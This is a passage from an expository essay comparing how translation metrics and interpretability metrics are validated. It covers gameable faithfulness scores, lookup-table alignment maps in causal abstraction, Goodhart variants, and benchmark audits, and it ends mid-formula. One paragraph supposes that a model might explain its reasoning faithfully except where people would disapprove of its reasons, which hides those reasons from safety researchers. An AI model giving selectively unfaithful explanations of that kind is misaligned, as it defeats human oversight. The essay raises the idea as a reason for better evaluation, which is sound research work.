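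The counterfactual test is 1-gameable on every dataset, meaning that an uninformative explanation can get a perfect score. The model only has to repeat its whole input as the explanation. E is then 1 whatever I is, so the two are independent and the average is 1.

An alternative is to use the correlation between mentions and impact. Independent quantities have a correlation of zero, so this score is at most 0-gameable. It has another weakness, though, which also follows from its formula. Let T be the share of words that mattered which the explanation mentions, F the share of words that did not matter which it mentions, and k the ratio of words that mattered to words that did not. For yes-or-no impact, the correlation is

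√k (T − F) / √[(Tk + F)((1 − T)k + 1 − F)].

In an invented example, one model's thorough explanations mention 80 per cent of the words that mattered and 20 per cent of the others, while another model's terse explanations mention 40 per cent of the words that mattered and 2 per cent of the others.

| Inserted words that mattered | Thorough model | Terse model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As many as did not (k = 1) | 0.60 | 0.47 |
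| One for every hundred that did not (k = 0.01) | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The ranking reverses although neither model has changed. When few words matter, the thorough model's unnecessary mentions far outnumber its correct ones. This is realistic, because random insertions rarely change an answer. On one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed a large Qwen model's answer.

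They therefore propose a third score, F-AUROC, which does not depend on k. Computing it means collecting explanations of several lengths from a model, plotting T against F for each length, and taking the area under the resulting outline. With a single length, the area is (1 + T − F)/2, so the thorough model would get 0.80 and the terse one 0.69 in both rows of the table. An uninformative explanation gets 0.5, the lowest possible value.

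These proofs rule out good scores only for explanations that carry no information. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could still score well with explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts no other kinds of word. A more worrying possibility is that a model could explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its reasons. Safety researchers most want to find those exceptions, but they might barely lower the model's average score on everyday questions.

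### A map that contains the answers

The swap tests in the MIB benchmark seem harder to fool, because they intervene on the model itself. In the carry example, a successful swap from 30 + 47 makes the model answer 32 to 17 + 25. Before the swap, researchers convert a layer's activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to the carry. They swap only those coordinates and convert everything back. The conversion, called an alignment map, has to be reversible. DAS uses only rotations, but causal abstraction, the general theory behind these tests, allows any reversible map.

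Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the test trivial. Given any network and any algorithm for the same task, there is an alignment map with which every swap succeeds. The proof requires five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
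- In every layer, some setting of the activations would make the network produce any given output.
- The network is big enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are mild for a large language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second almost surely holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if its arithmetic is exact. The third can fail because some models have words in their vocabulary that can never be their top prediction, but this seems to be rare.

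The map in the proof is a lookup table. There are only countably many inputs, and far more real numbers than that, so the map can give each input its own code number and write a version of it into every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the entire input, and so determines the value of the carry. Swapping the carry coordinate leaves the layer with the code for 30 + 47 in that coordinate and the code for 17 + 25 in the others. This combination never occurs in normal running, so the map can convert it back into any activations that are not already in use. The proof uses activations that make the rest of the network answer 32, which the third assumption guarantees are available.

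Here the map computes the answer, and the network only outputs it. The same method would also give a perfect score to the claim that the model adds by counting up in ones, provided the model has enough layers. If every hypothesis can score 100 per cent, that score is no reason to believe any of them. This theorem is the basis for Arad and colleagues' warning about the non-linear methods in their 2025 competition.

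The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on a small network that had learned to detect when two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The maps fitted two proposed algorithms almost perfectly in every layer, but stayed near 50 per cent on a third, probably because they were too small. On the task with Mary and John, flexible maps reached 100 per cent even in language models with random weights, which break the fifth assumption. So training can find at least some of the maps that give bad explanations high scores.

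### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, as DAS does. The small network in these experiments has 16 neurons per layer, and a rotation in 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles. That is too few to store a separate answer for every possible swap, so a high score is at least some evidence about the network. The evidence is not conclusive, because Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher scores with linear maps than the network got on the task. They suspect that even these maps had learned part of the task.

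Rotations also miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, and researchers disagree about how common that is. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks store some concepts this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept it for some small networks. One of these, trained to repeat sequences, stores each symbol's identity as a direction and its position as a length. But Geiger and colleagues know of no large pretrained language model that stores a variable with a causal role non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. Without such a reason, they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for a better score.

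Geiger, who helped develop DAS, and his co-authors defend causal abstraction without disputing the theorem, and they connect the issue to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988, and John Searle in 1992, that under a loose enough definition, ordinary physical systems implement all sorts of computations. Geiger and his co-authors are willing to accept a loose definition for networks, because even a contrived map gives real control over what the network does. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation, because a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations.

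They give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation, for instance that both pairs match. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, we can predict that the child will also manage arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. But a lookup table of shapes and faces has no entry for arrows. The remedy is therefore to fit the map on some inputs and test it on inputs of a different kind. Sutter and colleagues similarly trained their flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, and accuracy on the new names was low.

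This defence seems right to me in substance, but it implies that a swap score means nothing by itself. Someone has to decide which maps to allow and which inputs count as new, and Geiger and colleagues expect the right choice of map to vary with the system and the task.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The scrambled sentence, the copied input and the lookup table all score well without having the quality the score is meant to measure. Whether a field runs into such cases depends on how people use the score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimising for a metric can break its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

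The regressional form affects every imperfect metric. Suppose a method's score is its true quality plus independent noise. Whoever picks the highest score is then selecting for both quality and luck. If quality and noise both follow bell curves with the same variance, each accounts on average for half of a score's distance from the mean. A method that scores 8 points above the mean is therefore expected to be about 4 points better than average, and a leader 2 points ahead of the runner-up has an expected true lead of 1 point.

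With other variances, the share of the lead that is real is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

which equals the square of the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, about 81 per cent of an apparent lead is real.

This kind of error is fairly harmless, because the method with the top score still has the highest expected quality. In the equal-variance case, the top scorer among ten methods is on average 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical method, and among a hundred it is 1.8 better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy a score is can use Bayes' rule to discount it, as in this calculation.

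The calculation assumes a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of pushing a metric further depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. Depending on the tail, pushing further can be useless for the goal or harmful to it. Explanation scores can have large errors. For example, a model that copies its input gets 1 on the counterfactual test, though its explanations don't show which words mattered.

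The extremal form occurs when optimisation reaches cases where the usual relationship between a metric and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. Flexible alignment maps are a likely case in interpretability, since a swap score that is informative for rotations can be uninformative for a map that stores answers. Bayes' rule is little help in interpreting such a map's score if all past experience with the score comes from rotations.

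In the causal form, someone raises the metric without advancing the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades instead of teaching. BLEU allows this for translations that are too short. If a translation is half as long as its reference, adding meaningless words until the lengths match roughly halves the n-gram precisions, but the brevity penalty goes from 0.37 to 1, so the score rises.

The adversarial form involves other people with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Leaderboard entrants also respond to a reward set by someone else, though most presumably care about the science too.

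We can't tell from the formulas whether anyone exploits these weaknesses in practice, and the opportunities to do so differ between the two fields. Developers who tuned a translation system for BLEU could choose only among sentences the system was already likely to produce, and few of those would look like the scrambled ones above. A researcher who trains a flexible alignment map to make swaps succeed is searching directly for any map that does so, including one that supplies the answers itself.

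## Comparing BLEU and later metrics with human judgement

For two decades, researchers have compared BLEU scores with human ratings to learn how often the metric ranks real translation programs wrongly, which can't be worked out from the formula. The answer has depended on which programs they compared, and they have repeatedly had to improve the human ratings too.

### The winner that came sixth

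Callison-Burch and colleagues looked more closely at the 2005 NIST Arabic translation entry that ranked first with the judges but sixth by BLEU. They plotted the human scores of seven entries against their BLEU scores and calculated R², the share of the variation in human scores that a straight line accounts for. They did this with and without the entry the judges ranked first.

| R² between BLEU and human scores | All seven entries | Without the favourite |
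| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

From the same evaluation, one could report that BLEU is unrelated to fluency or that it is a good guide to it.

The favourite was unusual because English speakers who knew no Arabic had helped to make it, choosing among several machine translations of each phrase and then editing the result. Callison-Burch wrote the description of this entry for NIST but did not award the scores. An organiser who only wants to rank automatic systems could reasonably exclude it. But BLEU is meant to reward good translations regardless of how they were made, and one sentence shows how it failed to do so here.

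In one reference translation, Iran had announced that its foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott" a conference after Jordan's king accused Iran of "meddling" in Iraq. The edited entry used "will not attend" and "interfering" instead. Its two judges gave it 5 and 4 for both adequacy and fluency. The system that came second by BLEU produced a garbled sentence about "Kharazi's statements to the conference" that didn't mention a boycott, and it got 3 and 2 on both scales. Yet the garbled sentence matches the references in 27 single words, against 24 for the edited one, and in 20 word pairs, against 19. The edited sentence has more matches only in four-word runs, with 12 against 10.

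### Systran against a weak rival

BLEU can also underrate a program's unedited output. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained phrase-based systems on French and English parliamentary debates and had people compare two of them with Systran. One was trained on all the data, 14 to 15 million words in each language. The other, weaker system was trained on a sixty-fourth of the data, and its BLEU score on 2,000 sentences was only slightly higher than Systran's.

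Three judges rated 300 translated sentences from each of the three systems for fluency and adequacy. They preferred Systran to the weak rival, and Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU "vastly underestimates" Systran's quality. A likely reason is that the phrase-based systems learned their phrases from the same debates that supplied the reference translations. Systran's wording came from elsewhere, and BLEU gives no credit for a good phrase that isn't in a reference.

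The six automatic entries at NIST had all used similar methods, and BLEU worked well among them. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore advised using it to track changes to a single system, to compare systems of the same type and, until a better metric was available, to tune a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare systems built on very different principles. This matters for interpretability because the MIB benchmark compares sparse autoencoders with DAS and with plain dimensions of the activations. Those methods differ at least as much as Systran and a phrase-based system, so validating a score within one family of methods would not validate it for all of them.

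### The same metric in different years

For *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), Ehud Reiter collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgements from 34 papers. He concluded that they support using BLEU for its original purpose, giving developers of translation systems quick feedback, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of computer-written text, or testing scientific hypotheses.

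Reiter also found that BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German at WMT changed from year to year between 2006 and 2016, although BLEU hardly changed. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, suggest that the correlations were low in most years up to 2012 because of strong rule-based systems, which tend to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few teams entered such systems, and statistical ones had mostly overtaken them. Later, most entries were neural networks, and BLEU's correlations were high again. If this explanation is right, BLEU's correlations rose because teams had mostly stopped entering the systems it underrated.

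### How two bad systems can flatter a metric

By 2019, WMT's organisers were reporting correlations with human judgement above 0.8 for nearly every metric that used references. But for some language pairs, the correlation fell to zero or below when they looked only at the four best systems, which are the ones a developer most wants to tell apart.

Mathur and colleagues doubted that metrics did worse because the translations were good. They calculated correlations for every group of four neighbouring systems in the human ranking. For German into English, BLEU had a correlation of 1 with human judgement on the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 on the top four, although the two groups have three systems in common. Four points are too few for a stable correlation, especially when the systems are close in quality. The researchers concluded that WMT had too few systems to settle whether metrics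 do worse on good ones.

Outliers were a more serious problem. Of the 22 systems that translated from English into German, two were far worse than the rest. Any sensible metric gives such systems low scores, and that alone produces a high correlation with human judgement. The two human translators had a similar effect in the IBM team's first test of BLEU. The table shows how the correlations for three metrics change without the two bad systems. ESIM is a neural network trained on human ratings, and YiSi-2 compares the translation directly with the source text.

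| Correlation with judges, English into German | All 22 systems | Without two outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

YiSi-2's scores correlate fairly well with the judges' ratings across all 22 systems, but not when the two outliers are removed. For English into Kazakh, removing the outliers lowers BLEU's correlation from 0.85 to 0.58.

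Removing outliers requires a rule, since otherwise researchers could remove whatever is inconvenient. The usual rule discards scores that are too many standard deviations from the mean, but an outlier shifts the mean and inflates the standard deviation, so it can hide itself. Mathur and colleagues use medians instead. For human scores s, they calculate

MAD = 1.483 × median(|s − median(s)|) and z = (s − median(s)) / MAD,

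and discard a system if z is above 2.5 or below −2.5. Take seven invented systems with scores of 60, 70, 71, 72, 73, 74 and 75. The median is 72, and the median distance from it is 2, so MAD is about 3 and the worst system has a z of −4. It goes. With the mean and standard deviation, the same system would be only 2.1 standard deviations below average and would stay.

The rule uses only human scores so that a system isn't removed just because a metric badly misjudges it, since that misjudgement is evidence about the metric. Even so, removing outliers can hide a metric's failure. For Gujarati into English, most metrics gave a bad system too high a score, and removing that system raises BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.83 to 0.97. Mathur and colleagues therefore advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

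### What one BLEU point is worth

Researchers usually want to know whether a new system is better than an old one, and seldom need a correlation across twenty systems. Mathur and colleagues compared the difference in BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) with the difference in human ratings for 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT 2019.

The judges found a significant difference in half the pairs of systems whose BLEU scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. They found no significant difference in more than half the pairs whose scores differed significantly by up to 3 points, and about a quarter of the pairs that differed by 3 to 5 points were still of similar quality. Most published papers claimed gains of 1 or 2 points, and a difference of that size corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time.

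Journal and conference editors could not fix this by choosing a better threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude meaningless gains would also exclude most real ones, and lowering it enough to protect good ideas would let almost everything through. Checking BLEU against a second metric doesn't help much either, because the metrics share many of their errors. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, shared 80 per cent of its errors with BLEU. For each of the five metrics, over half of its errors were common to all five.

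### Metrics that learn from human ratings

BLEU gives no credit for "not attend" where the reference has "boycott". Later metrics use language models to detect that the two are close in meaning. Such a model represents each word in context as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. BERTScore, for instance, matches the words of a translation with the most similar words of the reference and calculates precision and recall from the similarities.

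COMET's developers trained it on people's ratings of translations. A multilingual language model converts the source sentence, the machine's translation and the reference into embeddings, and a second network combines the three into a single score. In training, the developers adjust both networks until that score comes close to the ones that judges gave to translations in past WMT competitions. Some versions leave out the reference, so they can score a translation of any text.

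However, COMET's scores are harder to explain than BLEU's. When BLEU gives a translation a low score, anyone can list the missing n-grams. COMET's score comes from a neural network that nobody fully understands and that may have picked up biases from the ratings it was trained on.

### Deciding which system to ship

The largest test of these metrics came from Microsoft, which had been collecting human ratings to decide which translation systems to release. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann et al., 2021) used 2.3 million ratings of sentences from 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages, whereas WMT rated about 170 systems a year. Microsoft's raters were paid bilingual speakers who scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the source text, without seeing a reference. In each campaign, they rated all the competing systems on the same sentences, usually about 500.

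Kocmi and colleagues measured accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which a metric and the raters favoured the same system. They avoided correlations because some learned metrics use different ranges for different languages, so a gap of a given size doesn't always mean the same thing. (*XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset for testing metrics across languages, confirmed such a bias. Averages over several languages of nine metrics' scores turned out to be inconsistent with human judgement.)

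The table gives the accuracy for all pairs and for pairs where the raters' preference was statistically significant. The last column covers only the statistically significant pairs from parliamentary discussions. chrF works like BLEU but matches short sequences of letters instead of words, so it can give partial credit when only a word's ending differs.

| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 significant pairs | 78 pairs on discussions |
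| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
| COMET without reference | 83.2 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 57.7 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 61.5 |

BLEU ranked the worse system higher in 203 of the 1,717 significant pairs. In half of these, the worse system led by at least 1.3 points, a gap that many researchers would have published as progress. Ignoring BLEU differences that could be due to chance raised its accuracy on all pairs from 74.6 to 83.4 per cent, but the raters did find a difference in more than a quarter of the pairs this excluded.

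COMET might have had an unfair advantage because it was trained on ratings of news translations at WMT, so Kocmi and colleagues removed all campaigns that used WMT's test sets from 2015 to 2020. They also looked separately at news translated into languages that WMT's judges had never rated. COMET reached 97.3 per cent on these languages and BLEU 89.9, so COMET's lead did not depend on training on ratings for those languages.

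Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to choose which new models to show to raters. The researchers wondered whether the developers had discarded good models this way, so they compared two kinds of pairs. When an internal model was paired with another company's system, BLEU matched the raters' ranking in 90.7 per cent of the significant pairs and COMET in 98.4 per cent. When a new internal model was paired with its predecessor, BLEU matched in 99.4 per cent and COMET in 98.1 per cent. BLEU's higher accuracy on the second kind makes sense if the raters saw only new models that had already beaten the old ones on BLEU, because any better model with a lower BLEU score would be missing from the data.

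Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, and it is fairly weak. BLEU's lead over COMET amounts to two of the 161 comparisons between internal models, and most metrics did about equally well. To find out whether relying on BLEU had made them reject better models, the developers would have to retrieve the rejected models and have people rate those too. But the example shows why a metric's accuracy on published systems can be misleading, since those systems may have been chosen for publication using that metric.

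The paper recommended COMET as the main metric, with chrF as a secondary metric and for languages that COMET doesn't cover, and advised against BLEU. The 2022 report on WMT's yearly comparison of metrics also advised against BLEU, in its subtitle "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". Many researchers still continued to report BLEU scores.

### The old metrics recover

People then began to use large language models (LLMs) both to translate and to judge translations. An LLM judge needs no training on ratings, because a researcher can simply give it the source text and the translation and ask for a score. "Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?", the report on WMT's 2024 comparison, found that learned metrics still did well on translations by LLMs.

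The next year's results were much less clear-cut. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 metrics and judges on 16 language pairs, including several new to the task, such as English into Maasai. They used paragraphs instead of single sentences and deliberately chose difficult ones.

To test how well a metric ranks systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a statistical test gives a p-value for the claim that the first is better, once from the human ratings and once from the metric. The pair contributes

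1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|,

and the score is the average over all pairs. If p is 0.02 from the ratings and 0.40 from the metric, the pair contributes 0.62. Both favour the same system, but the metric leaves in doubt what the ratings make clear. For individual paragraphs, the organisers counted how often a metric put two translations of the same paragraph in the same order as the judges did, or correctly scored them as equal.

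| WMT25, 14 language pairs with references | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of a paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| COMET without reference (2022 version) | 0.526 | 0.484 |

BLEU beat COMET at ranking systems three years after WMT's organisers had told the field to stop using it. MetricX-25, a newer learned metric, scored only 0.711. LLM judges were best at ranking systems but poor at ranking translations of a single paragraph. The leading metrics for paragraphs were chrF and two that compare embeddings without training on ratings. A prompted reasoning model had the best overall result, scoring 0.846 for systems and 0.549 for paragraphs.

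Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and could not fully explain it. They repeated the analysis with ordinary pairwise accuracy and got nearly the same ranking, so the new formula wasn't responsible. Part of the reason may be that some translation systems were built to do well on learned metrics. When the comparison used a selection of systems, COMET rose to 0.770, level with BLEU. The organisers also point to the texts being longer, harder and fewer, and to the wider range of languages. All of these would hurt a metric trained on ratings of ordinary sentences in a few languages, whereas BLEU has no training data for the test texts to differ from.

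The reference-free COMET did worse at ranking systems than a control the organisers included. The control scores a translation without using the source or a reference, so it can't measure whether the translation is accurate. It got 0.572, while the reference-free COMET, which does use the source, got 0.526.

Learned metrics are also weak at choosing between good translations. *In the Blind* (2026), a study of how to build reference translations automatically, tested three learned metrics on the WMT25 data. Each agreed with human preferences between two translations only 56 to 58 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. One of the three, xCOMET, also marks errors. It marked about nine times as many as a human annotator did, and it rated many errors that people considered minor as major or critical.

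In 2026, LLM judges did best on both tests. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces some of the WMT26 results for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, scored 0.924 for ranking systems, against 0.890 for chrF, 0.885 for a variant of BLEU and 0.862 for the 2022 version of COMET. For individual texts, the organisers now correlated differences in score with differences in human rating. Gemini got 0.736, COMET 0.610 and chrF 0.601. Giving Gemini a detailed list of error types to look for, as Tencent's method does, raised its result for individual texts from 0.736 to 0.744 but lowered its result for ranking systems from 0.924 to 0.920.

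The advice to give up BLEU still looks right, since better metrics exist, but the advice to replace it with COMET held up for only a few years. A metric trained on human ratings needs to be checked again whenever the texts, languages or systems change. WMT could detect the change in 2025 because it collects new ratings every year.

### Repairing the human ratings

All these comparisons treat human ratings as correct. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters scored its output as highly as professional translations. The raters had judged one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then asked professional translators to compare human and machine translations, either as single sentences or as whole documents. The translators preferred the human versions more strongly when they compared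 whole documents. A program may translate the same name in two ways, or use "he" for a woman mentioned two sentences earlier, even though each sentence looks perfect by itself. The finding of parity was partly a result of rating sentences in isolation. WMT (2026) now lists evaluation in context as a main focus of its metrics task.

Reference translations can also be flawed, because translators often stay close to the structure of the source text and so produce slightly unnatural wording. In *BLEU Might Be Guilty but References Are Not Innocent* (2020), Freitag and colleagues argued that scoring against such references penalises systems for writing more naturally. They had linguists paraphrase existing references as freely as possible, and scores against the paraphrases agreed better with human judgement, even for BLEU. Some of the errors that critics attributed to BLEU's formula may therefore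 have come from the references. According to Kocmi and colleagues, this work raised the question of whether researchers had wrongly discarded methods that improved translations.

A year later, in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues examined the human ratings by having professional translators re-evaluate WMT's 2020 entries for two language pairs. The translators marked each error and classified it under a scheme called MQM, rather than giving an overall impression. In the version that WMT now uses, a minor error generally subtracts one point and a major error five, so a translation with two minor errors and one major one gets −7. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from WMT's original raters, many of them crowd workers, and clearly preferred human translations to machine output. The crowd workers had tended to favour literal translations. Some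 automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

This weakens some of the evidence against BLEU. Mathur and colleagues used WMT's ordinary ratings from 2019, so some of the errors they attribute to metrics may have been the raters'. But Microsoft's raters were qualified bilinguals, and BLEU did badly in that study too. Translation researchers could resolve the conflict between crowd workers and metrics by asking more knowledgeable raters.

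Marking every error is expensive, so WMT used MQM for only two language pairs in 2025. For the other 14, annotators marked errors without classifying them and then chose a score from 0 to 100, with 33 for "flawed" and 66 for "good". In 2026, the organisers switched to a version in which annotators assess several translations at once. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry for detecting error-free translations, a task that requires a cut-off score. They had only ratings from the older procedure for setting the cut-off, so they looked for a system that would work about equally well over a range of cut-offs. Other researchers are trying to improve the annotations themselves. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), the original annotator or another expert reviews a finished annotation and adds, changes or deletes errors.

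Individual ratings are very noisy. Zheng and colleagues had ten annotators with degrees or training in English score 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged nearly 16 points. Experts then corrected the scores and averaged them to produce a standard ranking. On average, an annotator put two translations of the same text in the standard order only 54.7 per cent of the time, even though the standard was based on the annotators' own scores. Averages over hundreds of sentences are much more reliable, which is one reason metrics are easier to validate for whole systems than for single translations.

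A metric's agreement with people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested metrics on texts about chemistry, a subject the metrics had not been trained on. The metrics' agreement with the annotators was between 0.78 and 0.83, which would look good in most of the studies above, but the annotators agreed with each other at 0.96.

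## Checking interpretability metrics against known answers

Microsoft's researchers could check BLEU against human ratings. Interpretability researchers have no such ratings, so they test their metrics on cases where they know all or part of the answer. Some test them on explanations that are almost certainly bad. Others build networks around a known circuit, create data with known features, or check an explanation against the network's behaviour on new inputs.

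### Explanations that should lose

One film review shows why the metrics need testing. A network classifies "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive, and four highlighting methods, including LIME and word omission, give different accounts of which words mattered. One metric ranks LIME's account first and word omission's last, while another ranks word omission's first and LIME's last.

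Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, used this example to ask which of six metrics to trust. They defined a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D(F) = P(metric F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v).

Calculating this requires pairs of explanations where we already know which one is more faithful. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, because researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. To get around it, they paired explanations from standard methods with explanations that ignore the network and give every word a random importance between 0 and 1. If the random explanation happens to be more faithful in a share ε of the pairs, the estimate is wrong by at most ε, so a few such pairs have little effect.

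They used 8,000 pairs for each of three datasets and two kinds of network, BERT (a transformer) and a CNN (an older design). The table gives average diagnosticity in per cent.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | CNN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in confidence without the top words | 77 | 76 |
| Sufficiency | Fall in confidence with only the top words | 74 | 75 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises as words return, least important first | 73 | 75 |
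| Correlation | Whether a word's importance matches the effect of removing it | 67 | 71 |
| Decision flip, fraction | Share of words to delete before the answer changes | 68 | 64 |
| Decision flip, top word | Whether deleting the top word changes the answer | 8 | 10 |

The last metric looks worse than chance because of ties. Deleting one word seldom changes the network's answer, so both explanations usually score zero, and a tie counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need only five runs of the network per explanation. Monotonicity and correlation need one run per word, or about 190 for an average film review in one of the datasets.

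Comprehensiveness may have had an advantage in this comparison. Word omission, one of the standard methods, rates a word by how far confidence falls without it, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Telling explanations apart from random numbers is also an easy test. In the film review example, a metric has to choose between two serious explanations, and this kind of diagnosticity doesn't show that it can.

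*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) is a later attempt at a harder test. It covers explanations in words, for which random scores are hard to use. It edits copies of a model so that one treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both copies should answer "No" to the same question, but for different reasons, so a good metric should score each copy's explanation higher for that copy than for the other. Both explanations are fluent, so the metric can't succeed just by rejecting nonsense. However, the test depends on the edit really changing how the model reaches its answer, and in some tasks one explanation may be faithful to both copies.

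### Networks with a planted circuit

Another way to know the right explanation is to build the network from it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One of the programs calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The compiler turns the first step, which marks each letter as x or not x, into a block that works on one position at a time. It turns the second step, which averages the marks so far, into an attention head. Each variable gets its own directions in the activations, which have 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one each for the mark and the fraction. A method for finding circuits should pick out only that block and that head.

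Tracr networks look quite different from those produced by ordinary training. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) point out that most weights and activations in a Tracr network are zero, and that its concepts never share directions. A method could do well on such a network by discarding the zeros, which would not help with a language model.

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained more realistic networks to contain a given circuit. They took a program with known steps and assigned each step to a component of a new network. In training, they ran the program and the network on one input, replaced the value of one step in both with its value on a second input, and penalised the network if its answer differed from the program's. An earlier version of this procedure never intervened on components outside the circuit, so a network trained to calculate 3x + 2 could respond correctly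 to every swap and still do part of the calculation in a component that was supposed to be idle. Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of outside components and penalised any change in the answer. They trained their 16 main networks until every swap of either kind had the right effect on the validation data.

The collection has 86 networks. 85 are based on Tracr programs, and one does a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task. Earlier results had left it unclear whether ACDC was better than a competing method called subnetwork probing, but ACDC clearly beat it on the 16 main networks, with a p-value of about 0.0004. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which saves time by using gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, did poorly, but a refinement called EAP-IG rivalled ACDC.

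Gupta and colleagues checked whether their networks were realistic by ablating the components that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and measuring the remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for their networks resembled those for ordinarily trained ones more closely than Tracr's did. But each network does only one task and has too few concepts for them to overlap. The networks are also trained to respond sensibly when activations are swapped, which is how many circuit metrics work. Language models aren't trained this way, so a metric may look more reliable on these networks than it would on GPT-2.

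Published analyses are the nearest thing to an answer key for real language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) uses six of them to test whether an AI system can reproduce explanations by human researchers. These analyses rest on experiments, so they are better evidence than the words that annotators highlight for ERASER. But they are still not certain, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites findings that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency. On the Mary-and-John task, researchers find different parts of the known circuit depending on how they corrupt the input and which metric they use, and no combination finds all of it. Researchers also can't judge a new circuit by its resemblance to a published one, because a moderate overlap between two circuits doesn't predict faithfulness.

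### An audit of SAEBench

Developers of sparse autoencoders compare their designs on a suite of tests that Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues introduced in *SAEBench* (2025). David Chanin, who had worked on one of its metrics, audited the suite in May 2026. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six metrics of overall quality:

- For sparse probing, researchers pick the k features that best indicate some property of a text, such as its language, and train a simple classifier on those features alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on five datasets.
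- The sae-probes metric is the same test with 113 datasets and a more careful way of fitting the classifier.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, trained for example on texts where all the doctors are men. Researchers delete the N features most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. Researchers delete the N features that matter most to one classifier and compare the damage to it with the damage to the others.
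- For automated interpretation, one language model describes a feature, and a second uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
- For RAVEL, which MIB also uses, researchers try to change one fact about a city without changing the others.

The simplest of Chanin's three tests was to run each metric five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of s, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

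2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

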